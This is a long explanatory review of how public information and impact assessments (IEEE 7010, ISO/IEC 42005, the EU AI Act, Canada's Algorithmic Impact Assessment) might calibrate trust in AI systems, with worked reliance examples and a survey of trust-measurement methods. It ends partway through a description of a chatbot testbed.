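# Whether public information about AI risks and benefits brings trust in autonomous systems to the right level

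## What is calibrated trust in an autonomous system?

Researchers who study how people work with machines use "calibrated trust" to mean trust that matches how far a system deserves it. Autonomous and intelligent systems are AI programs and machines that act or give advice with little human intervention. The term comes from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, and it covers everything from chatbots to driverless cars. People can rely on a system that will fail or refuse one that would have helped. Standards bodies and governments hope that publishing how these systems benefit and harm people will reduce both errors, and testing that hope requires some idea of how much trust is right.

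### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the field takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that attitude for a given task and setting. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or doing what it recommends.

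Suppose a driver follows a navigation app to a hospital appointment. The app is excellent on main roads and poor on farm tracks. Its trustworthiness is how well it performs on each, regardless of what the driver thinks. Her trust is her expectation that it will get her there on time, and she relies on it when she turns left because the arrow points left.

The three usually go together, but not always. A driver lost in an unfamiliar town may think little of the app and follow it anyway because she has nothing better. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same point about people who have to rely on systems they do not highly trust. Another driver may think the app is superb but leave it off because typing in the address takes longer than the trip. Lee and See explain such gaps using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes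 shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model, so other factors, such as workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability, can still affect whether a person relies on the system. They describe a driving-simulator study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were sure of their own knowledge, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

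A change in how much people say they trust a system is weak evidence that they rely on it more or less than before. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of experiments on AI advice, found that falls in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching falls in reliance.

Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider trust a kind of reliance but more than mere reliance, because a person who trusts can be betrayed. A navigation app can fail its user, but it is hard to see how it could betray her. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it still reflects its designers' intentions. They therefore list three kinds of information on which people can base their trust: the system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose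 (why its designers built it).

### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research in cockpits, factories and other workplaces, which grouped its findings under use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator voluntarily switching the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring properly or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, which operators often do after too many false alarms. Abuse is designers and managers automating a job without regard for how this affects the person who does the rest of it.

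Lee and See give an example of each of the two operator errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, and it drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Over-trust is trusting a system more than it deserves, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trusting it less than it deserves. These attitudes can lead to the behaviors of misuse and disuse, respectively, but they don't always, because other factors also affect what people do.

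### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe good trust by three properties, not just by whether there is too much or too little of it. A person's trust can have one of these properties without the others.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts every navigation app roughly equally has poor resolution, because large differences in the apps' quality lead to only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or to a particular moment (temporal specificity). A driver shows functional specificity by trusting the app's routes on motorways but doubting them on farm tracks, and temporal specificity by doubting all its routes when the signal drops.

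People can manage functional specificity, at least in a laboratory. In experiments with simulated plants that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Temporal specificity is harder. After a fault, trust fell and then recovered gradually, with the effect fading roughly exponentially, so operators' trust lagged behind the machine's current condition. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* that trustworthiness can change too. A software update can suddenly make a previously correct level of trust wrong, even if nothing about the user has changed.

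### Why moderate trust may be the wrong trust

Public documents often speak of "moderating" trust or fear, which can mean pulling extreme views toward the middle. Calibration is different because the right level of trust may itself be extreme. A pocket calculator deserves almost total trust, while a diagnostic program that does no better than a coin flip deserves almost none. Someone who moves from deep suspicion of that program to a moderate view has become less well calibrated. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, describes the aim as "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy". Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and lower trust should not be the aim either.

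Current research still confuses how much people trust a system with whether that trust matches how well the system works. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 938 people watched short videos about facial recognition, either for police work or for payments, and filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The researchers proposed reading scores up to 2.30 as under-trust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate, and 3.61 and above as over-trust. They set these bands by matching scores to phrases such as "I trust it completely", which they had decided in advance to treat as a sign of over-trust. They say the bands are not normative, and they wonder whether the clustering of "adequate" scores around the midpoint reflects their own framing. The bands may be useful as a prompt for reflection, but they cannot test calibration because the study did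 not measure how well either technology works.

A trusting disposition is not a reliable sign of bad judgement. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to measure "complacency", the general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores caught 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores caught 18.7%.

A numerical example shows what goes wrong when people look only at the amount of trust. Suppose a system advises a person on 100 cases. The system is right 90% of the time on the 80 routine cases and 60% of the time on the 20 rare ones. The person alone is right 75% of the time on both kinds.

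| How the person relies on the system | Right in 80 routine cases | Right in 20 rare cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Never | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Only in routine cases | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| In half of each kind | 66 | 13.5 | 79.5 |

The best policy is to follow the system in routine cases and ignore it in rare ones. A person who always follows it therefore relies on it too much. If an accurate warning that the system makes mistakes lowers her trust, she may start following it only half the time, in both routine and rare cases. Although she had trusted the system too much, trusting it less in this way makes her decisions worse, and her score falls from 84 to 79.5.

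If a person relies on the system at the same rate *r* in every kind of case, the expected score is 84*r* + 75(1 − *r*), or 75 + 9*r*. Any across-the-board cut in *r* therefore lowers the score, as it would whenever the system is more accurate than the person on average. If the person alone had been right 88% of the time, the same warning would have raised the score from 84 to 86. A survey that recorded only the fall in trust would show the same result in both situations.

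A warning about the rare cases would do better because it is specific. Even if it only halved reliance in those cases and left reliance elsewhere unchanged, the score would rise to 85.5. Someone who learns that the system is right 84% of the time overall, and believes the same of every case, has perfectly calibrated trust in the system as a whole but still misses the three extra correct answers.

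Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, formally separate the two faults by asking how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they relied on the system exactly as often as the real person does. After the warning, the person in the example relies on it in 50 cases out of 100. An ideal decision-maker would rely on it in 50 routine cases and score 82.5. The best possible score is 87, so she loses 4.5 points by relying at the wrong rate, which is called reliance loss. Her actual score is 79.5, so she loses another 3 points by relying in the wrong cases, which is called discrimination loss. Her total loss is 7.5 points, compared with 3 before the warning, all of which came from relying too often. For simplicity, these sums count every case and use only the routine-or-rare distinction, whereas Guo and colleagues count only cases where person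 and system disagree, and let the ideal decision-maker use everything visible in each case.

Guo and colleagues judge a person's reliance against what a rational person could have done with the same information. This standard avoids a problem with the common definition, under which reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the system's correct advice and rejects its wrong advice. Nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. A person who follows the best policy in the table will accept eight bad recommendations in 80 routine cases. The common definition counts each one as over-reliance, although she had no better option with the information in the example.

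### People who never operate the system

All of this assumes someone who sees the system's output, compares it with their own judgement and decides. A pilot is in that position, as is a caseworker who receives a program's recommendation about a benefits claim, but the claimant is not. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) notes that research on AI in benefits offices has paid less attention to how claimants see these systems than to the views of caseworkers, who are the direct users.

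Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, think most of the public is in the claimant's position: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." They find that the usual account of how trust forms fails for the public at every stage. Most people lack the expertise to judge whether a system is trustworthy. There are also far too many systems to judge one by one, and people encounter many of them without knowing it. The account also assumes that people understand a risk when they decide whether to accept it, and that they have a choice when they act on that decision, but the claimant cannot switch to a benefits office with different software.

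Suppose the 100 cases above are benefit claims. Her chance of a correct decision is 87% if the caseworker follows the program only in routine cases, 84% if the caseworker always follows it, and 79.5% if the caseworker ignores it in a random half of cases. Since the program is the same each time, how much she should trust the whole arrangement depends on whether the caseworker's trust is well placed, and she will probably never meet the caseworker either. Lee and See use "meta trust" to mean one person's trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. Knowles and Richards make the related point that a service with a biased program can be trustworthy if a human corrects for the bias, and a service with a good program can still be bad.

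The public's trust has at least three objects: the system itself, together with whoever operates it; its maker, who knows how the system performed in testing and may have reasons not to tell; and the regulator, who could find a harmful system and stop it. People already rely on regulation in other parts of life. Lee and See observe that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and rules that govern the profession. Knowles and Richards want the same for AI. The trust they have in mind is confidence that somebody sets rules for AI companies and enforces them, not trust in the companies themselves. This confidence can also be miscalibrated. A claimant who feels safe because a regulator exists is over-trusting if that regulator has no power to inspect the program.

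In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel (2026) objects to policies that treat trustworthiness as a property of the system and leave out the corporation behind it. Angel argues that these policies play down the imbalance of power between the parties and the vulnerability of the weaker one, both of which define a trust relationship. The argument concerns law and policy, not how ordinary people actually divide their trust between the system and the corporation.

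People do seem able to divide their trust. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed attitudes to AI in 24 countries and stress that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators are not interchangeable. Some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to steer it, and others because they distrust the human officials it might replace, though the study's data cannot show which motive is at work. The survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also treats trust in government, in AI companies and in AI technology as separate quantities. A single question, "Do you trust AI?", would combine all three, even though a published report of harm could lower a reader's trust in the maker while raising trust in the regulator that forced the disclosure.

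## Why would publishing impact assessments be expected to correct public trust?

An impact assessment is a structured procedure for identifying and recording what a system does, or is likely to do, to people. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book-length set of recommendations whose first edition appeared in 2019, expresses the hope that such information can correct both over-trust and needless fear. Committees of volunteers wrote it, and their views are not necessarily the IEEE's own, according to a notice at the front. The chapters on policy, well-being and law each contain only part of the argument.

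### Where the claim comes from

The policy committee wants companies, universities and governments to give the public an accurate account of what these systems could do, both good and bad. The stated purpose is better decision-making. The committee recommends outreach on risks, rewards and the rules and tests that protect people, and it wants independent journalists to have access to technical experts. It also worries that failures and public controversies could lead to policies that needlessly hold back innovation. These recommendations concern information about AI in general and don't depend on assessing a particular product.

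The well-being committee wants makers to assess their systems by how they affect people's lives as well as by profit. It lists trust among the rewards for doing so, next to financial savings and innovation, and so treats trust as a business asset that a company can never have too much of. The committee also suggests that makers give stakeholders (anyone a system affects) reports on the system's expected or actual outcomes, so that users and third parties can judge its effect on well-being. It does not say that these reports would bring anyone's trust to the right level.

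IEEE's law committee makes that argument only for AI in courts, policing and legal practice. It warns against both "uninformed adoption", which means using a system without proper controls or for purposes nobody has validated, and "uninformed avoidance", which means distrusting every application, including safe and effective ones, because people do not know what safe operation requires. Its remedy for both is "informed trust", based on clear and accurate information about how well a system works and how competent its operators are. The committee accepts that good measurements will sometimes produce distrust, when the results justify it. Informed trust is therefore close to what researchers call calibration.

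The committee sets six conditions for measurement. The metric must be meaningful to its users, the methods scientifically sound, and the test data similar to what the system will face in practice. Practitioners must know of the measurements and accept them as evidence. They must also carry them out, and open the methods and results to scrutiny by experts and the public. For laypeople, the committee wants a simple summary figure, like a car's safety rating. It doubts that the market will supply one, because developers focus on metrics that help research and development.

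Its best example is the search for evidence in lawsuits. By 2008 lawyers could use software to find relevant documents in large collections of email, but few did, because they were unsure that it worked well enough for them to defend its use in court. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun studies that measured such systems' recall, the share of the relevant documents that they find, and precision, the share of the documents they pick out that are relevant. Some systems reached 80% on both. A follow-up study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that two automated systems outperformed human reviewers, and a US magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, drew on it when he approved the use of such software.

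Public measurement seems to have reduced unwarranted avoidance here. But the readers were lawyers and judges who had professional reasons to study the results, and the researchers could count the software's mistakes and compare it directly with the human alternative. A family choosing a companion robot for a grandmother has none of these advantages.

*A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* (Musikanski, 2020) also focuses on measurement, arguing that trust in AI can come from metrics that track how a product affects individuals and communities, but will not come from manufacturers declaring themselves accountable. A maker's wish to avoid harm counts for little if the maker has optimised the product for sales and profit.

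Musikanski's argument has some merit. A declaration takes almost no effort and cannot turn out badly for the company, whereas a measurement can. But much of this advantage disappears if the company picks the indicators, collects the data and decides whether anyone else sees the results. Musikanski, who chaired the working group that wrote the IEEE's standard on well-being, offers no evidence that measurement changes what the public believes. The argument also covers only gaining trust, while an honest measurement of a harmful product should reduce trust.

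### The well-being impact assessment, activity by activity

That standard is IEEE 7010-2020, published in May 2020. It is a "recommended practice", which sets out what organisations should do but does not require them to do it. Its core is a well-being impact assessment with five activities. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), a paper by members of the standard's working group, describes these activities.

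For example, IEEE's well-being committee imagined a company that rushed a companion robot for older people in assisted living to market. Because the company hadn't considered well-being, the robot made residents lonelier and more helpless. The details of the assessment below are hypothetical.

The maker begins by doing an internal analysis and talking with the people the robot might affect. The maker then answers five questions: what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including unintended users), who else it could affect, and which good and bad effects are likely and how to deal with them. The intended users are residents, but a night nurse might also use the robot to watch a corridor. Relatives, care staff and residents who refuse the robot all count as stakeholders.

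Interviews and focus groups then test the maker's guesses. The well-being committee cites a project on smart wheelchairs in which some users were delighted by the extra mobility, while others expected less social contact and more isolation. Residents could disagree in the same way about a robot that fetches and carries.

Next the maker builds a dashboard of indicators. The standard has twelve domains of well-being: affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. For each indicator, the maker records its source, its domain, why it was chosen and any adaptation. Some established indicators describe whole countries, so they need adapting for a smaller setting, such as a care home with forty residents.

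IEEE's well-being committee distinguishes four kinds of indicator. Subjective indicators come from asking people about their feelings or their satisfaction with life. Objective indicators are facts such as income or illness. Composite indicators merge several measures into one figure, as the United Nations does in its Human Development Index. Researchers can also estimate the mood of a region or a group from social media posts, although this would reveal little about one care home. A small dashboard for the robot might look like this:

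| Domain | Possible indicator | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | How lonely residents felt in the past week, from 0 to 10 | Subjective |
| Satisfaction with life | Residents' rating of their life as a whole | Subjective |
| Community | Visits received and shared meals attended each week | Objective |
| Health | Falls and hospital admissions | Objective |
| Work | Hours that staff spend talking with residents | Objective |

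A single figure combining these would be the easiest to publish and perhaps the least useful. If residents fell less often but felt lonelier, the figure might not change, although a family would want to know about both.

The third activity is to plan and carry out the data collection. The maker needs a baseline from before the robot arrives, repeated measurements afterwards, and data on similar people without one. Suppose average loneliness rises from 5.0 in September to 5.5 in January in homes with the robot, and from 5.0 to 6.0 in similar homes without it, perhaps because relatives visit less in winter. The estimated effect of the robot is then (5.5 − 5.0) − (6.0 − 5.0) = −0.5, or half a point less loneliness. A report that gave only the figures for homes with the robot would turn readers against it, because they would think it had made people lonelier.

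Even the full calculation assumes that loneliness would have changed equally in both groups without the robot. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to attribute a change in well-being to a particular product, but they think this is a reason to improve the assessment, not abandon it. They also warn that the data can be highly sensitive, since they may include health measurements and facial expressions. In a small home, detailed results could reveal who is depressed, so a maker who publishes them has to leave some detail out.

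In the fourth activity, the maker analyses the data and improves the product. For example, it might find that staff visit a resident less often once a robot sits by the bed, and redesign the robot to call a person more readily. The standard lets the organisation decide most of its response. The well-being committee took a firmer position in 2019, writing that makers should be prepared to change a technology significantly, or even roll it back, if it reduces well-being as the affected people define it.

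The last activity is iteration, in which the maker repeats the assessment, refines the dashboard and collects better data. Schiff and colleagues mention external reporting only at this point, writing that organisations "can report both internally and externally to users and stakeholders", which is weak wording for a document about what organisations should do.

### A standard for makers, not for the public

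IEEE 7010 does not appear to be meant to correct public trust. IEEE (2020) lists the standard's purposes as guiding product development, finding areas for improvement, managing risk, assessing performance, and identifying intended and unintended users, uses and impacts. The list does not include public trust, public fear or publication.

Schiff and colleagues describe the standard's intended audience as "AI creators", meaning organisations that design, deploy, buy or evaluate these systems. They mention that trust and brand quality improve when a company improves people's well-being. They knew of no one who had yet used the standard. A follow-on project that applies it to corporate environmental and social goals has a similar audience, and IEEE notes that the project sets no metrics for measurement or reporting.

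The assessment could still improve calibration even if nobody outside the company reads it. Suppose families trust the robot more than it deserves, and the assessment leads the maker to fix what makes residents lonely. The families' trust has not changed, but the robot now deserves more of it, so the gap has narrowed. This may be the procedure's most realistic benefit, but it does not help people who fear the robot without cause. They need to hear about the results, and improving the robot makes their fear even less warranted.

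### What people outside the organisation can see

Other schemes vary considerably in how much they reveal. The one most similar to IEEE 7010 is ISO/IEC 42005:2025, guidance from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on assessing how AI systems affect people and society. It covers a system's intended uses, performance, data quality, risks and benefits, and measures against harm. IEC's *Measuring the impact of AI systems* (2025) presents such assessments as a way for companies to make AI safer and "help cultivate trust". The article does not mention publishing the results, and the aim is again to increase trust.

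Canada and the European Union instead require impact assessments by law. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

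| Scheme | Who assesses | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010-2020 | Any organisation that chooses to | Whatever the organisation releases |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Any organisation that chooses to | Whatever the organisation releases |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | The final results, on a government website |
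| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, for listed high-risk uses | A summary in an EU database if the deployer is a public authority, but not for policing, migration or border control |

The claimant whose benefits office uses a program to judge claims would therefore learn the most in Canada, if the office is federal. In the EU she could read a summary. A bank customer in the EU whose loan depends on an AI credit score might not get even a summary, because the bank sends its assessment to a regulator and doesn't have to register a summary. Neither law would normally cover the companion robot. The EU duty might apply if a public care home used a robot that read residents' emotions from their faces, since the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

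The EU duty does not apply yet, so nobody can study how Europeans respond to the summaries in practice. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which are the ones that can require a fundamental rights assessment.

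Even a fully public assessment may not contain what a person needs to decide how far to trust a system. Canada's impact level reflects the stakes of a decision and how reversible its consequences are, not the system's accuracy. An excellent program that makes grave decisions can have a higher level than a poor program that makes trivial ones, so a reader who takes the level as a grade for quality will trust the wrong program.

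### The six links between an assessment and better-placed trust

Accurate information should correct errors in both directions. Suppose a companion robot eases loneliness for six in ten residents, but one relative expects it to help nine in ten and another expects two in ten. If both read an accurate report and move halfway from their old estimate to the published one, the first will expect 7.5 in ten and the second four in ten, so each will have halved their error. The publisher doesn't need to know beforehand who trusts the robot too much or too little.

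More generally, let *w* be the weight a reader gives to the report, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (accepting it completely). If the reader's estimate was wrong by *e* and the report is wrong by *b*, the reader's new error is (1 − *w*)*e* + *wb*. When the report is accurate, *b* is zero and the error shrinks, whether the reader had guessed too high or too low. Such estimates are only one influence on trust.

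A published assessment can correct public trust only if it is accurate and people see it, understand it, believe it, and apply it to the right system and task.

The more persuasive an inaccurate report is, the more it misleads readers whose expectations were already correct. If the robot helps six residents in ten but the report claims eight, a reader who had expected six and gives the report half weight will now expect seven. Makers who assess their own products have an obvious reason to overstate the benefit. The difficulty with the Canadian and EU assessments is instead that they are largely forecasts, because departments and deployers prepare them before a system goes into use. The IEEE's procedure also calls for measurements afterwards.

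Under the voluntary standards, the assessor decides whether to publish, and people with a great deal at stake sometimes get no information. IEEE's law committee recounts *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence based partly on an algorithm's risk score. Neither the trial court nor the defendant had access to the method behind the score. If companies publish only their favourable assessments, readers will think the products on the market are better than they are, even if each report is accurate.

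People then have to see the report before they decide. A document on a government portal or a company's website does little to help a daughter who signs the care home's contract at the reception desk. It helps even less when people do not know that an AI system is involved, which Knowles and Richards think is common among the public. If the company does not publish the report, or nobody sees it, trust stays the same.

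A misunderstanding can do more harm than that. The pessimistic relative might read "six in ten" as the robot's chance of working on any given day. She might also take a long list of risks as a sign that the robot is unusually dangerous, when the maker has only been unusually thorough. Her trust would change, but not towards the right level. To address this, the law committee proposes writing separately for experts and laypeople, with detailed metrics for engineers and one clear figure for everyone else, which helps only if it describes what they care about.

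The weight that readers give to a report depends partly on what they already think of its source. The pessimist may distrust the manufacturer as well as the robot. If she gives the manufacturer's report a weight of 0.1, her estimate rises from 2 to only 2.4. The optimist, who admires the company, may accept everything in the report. A company's own report may therefore do least for the people whose fear it is supposed to relieve, and an exaggerated one will mislead the company's admirers most. An independent assessor could solve this problem, provided that people trust the assessor.

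Most people will probably never read an assessment, but they may not have to, because a care inspector or a journalist can read it for them. This is presumably one reason the policy committee wants journalists to have technical help. Peck's ruling may have similarly let lawyers rely on a judge's approval instead of working through the studies themselves. Relying on an intermediary makes the information easier to see and understand, but the daughter now has to judge whether the inspector is competent and independent, and the inspector has to pass on the findings without leaving out what matters to her.

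Finally, people have to apply what they learn to the right system and the right task. IEEE's law committee distinguishes validating a single system, which shows whether it worked in a specific instance, from benchmarking, which compares several systems on the same task and shows whether such systems can work at all. A benchmark in which the best companion robots reduce loneliness is weak evidence about the cheaper model that a care home has bought. Even if that model was validated in another home, the result may not hold for residents with dementia. A daughter who correctly learns that the robot is good company may also start to rely on it to remind her mother to take her heart medicine, a task nobody has tested it on.

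## How is trust measured, and how can researchers tell whether it is calibrated?

To find out whether a published assessment has brought someone's trust closer to the right level, a researcher has to measure both the person's trust and how much trust the system deserves. Most studies measure only the person's trust, using questionnaires or single questions, observations of behavior, or occasionally physical reactions such as heart rate. The results can differ a good deal depending on the method.

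### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

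Scores on this scale depend on how well a system performs. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a study in which 270 people in the United States read about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or an app that diagnoses illness. Some read about a version that performed well and others about one that performed badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the good versions, a very large difference. Trust scores, together with a few other facts about the respondents and the systems, explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people said they would use the system.

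People's stated intentions are easier to predict than their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. This is much lower than the earlier percentage, although the two are not strictly comparable because the studies used different questionnaires.

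The Jian scale also has known faults. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that it skews answers towards positive ratings. If the bias is constant, it cancels out when researchers compare two groups on the same scale, but not when they interpret a single score as high or low, as judging over-trust requires. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales (2025) add that the developers tested single words, while the finished scale consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements.

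Jian and colleagues assumed that distrust is the opposite of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested this assumption with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a self-driving car and a chatbot. The scale worked acceptably only after the researchers dropped some statements and scored trust and distrust separately. A single average can therefore hide the difference between having no strong views and feeling both trust and distrust. Someone in the first group who answers 4 to every statement will score 4.0. Someone in the second who answers 6 to every statement, perhaps because she admires the system's skill but suspects its maker's motives, will score 4.3. An honest report on benefits and harms could move a reader from the first set of answers to the second and barely change the average.

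Many researchers also reword the scale, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes to established questionnaires. The new wording can change what respondents have in mind, and few researchers check whether the altered scale still works.

Another common approach, from the management scholar Harrison McKnight and colleagues, separates beliefs about a technology from intentions to depend on it. They developed their questions for online legal advice, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adapted eleven of them to chatbots that answer health questions. The beliefs concern competence ("They are effective in providing health information"), integrity ("I would characterize them as honest") and benevolence ("They are interested in my well-being,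 not just their own interests"). The intentions include relying on chatbots "in a tough health situation", acting on their advice and giving them one's name, address and phone number.

Zhou and colleagues average all eleven answers into one score, although their respondents agreed more with the statements about beliefs than with those about intentions. A person who thinks a chatbot is competent but won't give it her address therefore gets a lower score, even though withholding it may be good judgement. One adapted statement is about willingness to pay to use the hospital or clinic "backing these technologies", but general-purpose chatbots usually have no hospital or clinic behind them.

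Researchers have since written scales specifically for AI, some with similar names. The Trust Scale for the AI Context, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2023, has eight statements and did well in Scharowski and colleagues' tests. The Trust in AI Scale, which Choung and colleagues published the same year, has eleven, including that the system "is likely reliable". It gives one score for "functionality trust", meaning trust in the system's competence, and another for "human-like trust", which covers benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) tried to measure benevolence and integrity separately, but the two correlated at 0.966, so respondents hardly distinguished a system's good intentions from its honesty.

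Other scales count different things as trust. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed a ten-item scale that partly measures whether people base their trust on explanations and traceable sources. The scale that Beltrão and colleagues used in their facial recognition study includes the belief that legal and other safeguards are in place, so a new law could raise people's scores even if their opinion of the technology stayed the same. This makes studies of public information hard to compare, because two studies that both report "higher trust" may have measured changes in different attitudes.

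### Single questions and the "trust paradox"

Pollsters rarely have room for twelve statements, so they ask one question, such as how much the respondent trusts AI. Each respondent then has to decide what "AI" and "trust" mean. A careless answer also distorts a respondent's score more, because there are no other answers to average it with.

Experimenters also use single questions. Zhou and colleagues asked people how confident they were "in deciding when and whether to use" chatbots for health information. The answers measure only how competent people feel, so someone who regularly asks a chatbot the wrong questions may still report high confidence.

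People answer differently when asked whether they support AI than when asked whether they trust it. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,008 US citizens in October 2022. Respondents read descriptions of hypothetical AI applications in five areas: cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. The researchers randomly varied the area, how much control humans kept, how accurate the system was and who regulated it. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether they supported using AI for that purpose and whether they trusted it.

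Support was higher than trust in all five areas. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the gap ranged from 0.045 for social media moderation to 0.059 for police surveillance. Kreps and colleagues use the term "trust paradox" for this willingness to support or use AI that one does not trust.

The name overstates the result. A gap of 0.05 is about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale, and average trust was slightly above the midpoint. Some respondents may well have supported AI that they distrusted, but the averages do not show that most did. No one in the study used any of the technology. The gap was also just as large (0.052) for descriptions in which humans were in control with no machine assistance, so people may give higher answers to questions about support than to questions about trust, whether or not a machine is involved.

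In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues looked for beliefs that could explain people's attitudes. Four seemed to matter: fear of missing out, a belief that benefits outweigh risks, a belief that AI does the job efficiently, and optimism about future safeguards. Beliefs about transparency had no statistically significant effect. But the four beliefs were related to trust in almost the same way as to support, so they can't explain why support is higher. The researchers accept that this experiment does not study the paradox directly.

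Even a small gap between support for AI and trust in it matters when governments track public attitudes, because a campaign that persuades people that AI is inevitable or useful might raise their support without changing their trust.

### Behaviour and physiological signals

Researchers can also watch what people do. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI system's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopts the system's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the system's estimate as a share of the gap between it and their own. If a driver expects a trip to take 40 minutes, her app predicts 60 and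 she settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 minutes, a weight of 0.75. In a partly automated car, researchers can record how often and how quickly the driver takes over control.

These measures capture reliance, which is often what matters for safety, but they reveal little about the reasons for it. A driver who leaves the car in control may trust it, or she may be looking at her phone and have missed the danger. Another problem is that the agreement fraction counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 studies they reviewed used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction, neither of which accounts for whether the advice was right.

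Researchers can record physiological signals, such as heart rate, sweating and eye movements, continuously without interrupting anyone, but the signals are hard to interpret. *CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) points out that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. A passenger's pulse may rise because she doubts the car's brakes or because she is late for work. Physiological signals also cannot show how much people trust a system they never interact with, such as one used by a claimant's benefits office.

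### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

The most direct way to check calibration is to subtract the system's trustworthiness from the person's trust. Ding and colleagues did this in CRiDiT, a chatbot testbed that keeps a running estimate of the user's trust, *H*, and of the system's trustworthiness, *M*, both from 0 to 1. The gap is

Δ = *H* − *M*

The researchers also set a tolerance, *τ*. The testbed classes a user as well calibrated if the gap, Δ, is from −*τ* to *τ*, over-trusting if it is above *τ*, and under-trusting if it is below −*τ*. The tolerance was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

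Fifteen people tried the testbed, producing 144 recorded steps. The estimate of their trust came mostly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers and partly from their ratings. The estimate of trustworthiness changed when an observer recorded something good or bad about an answer, including flaws the researchers had planted.

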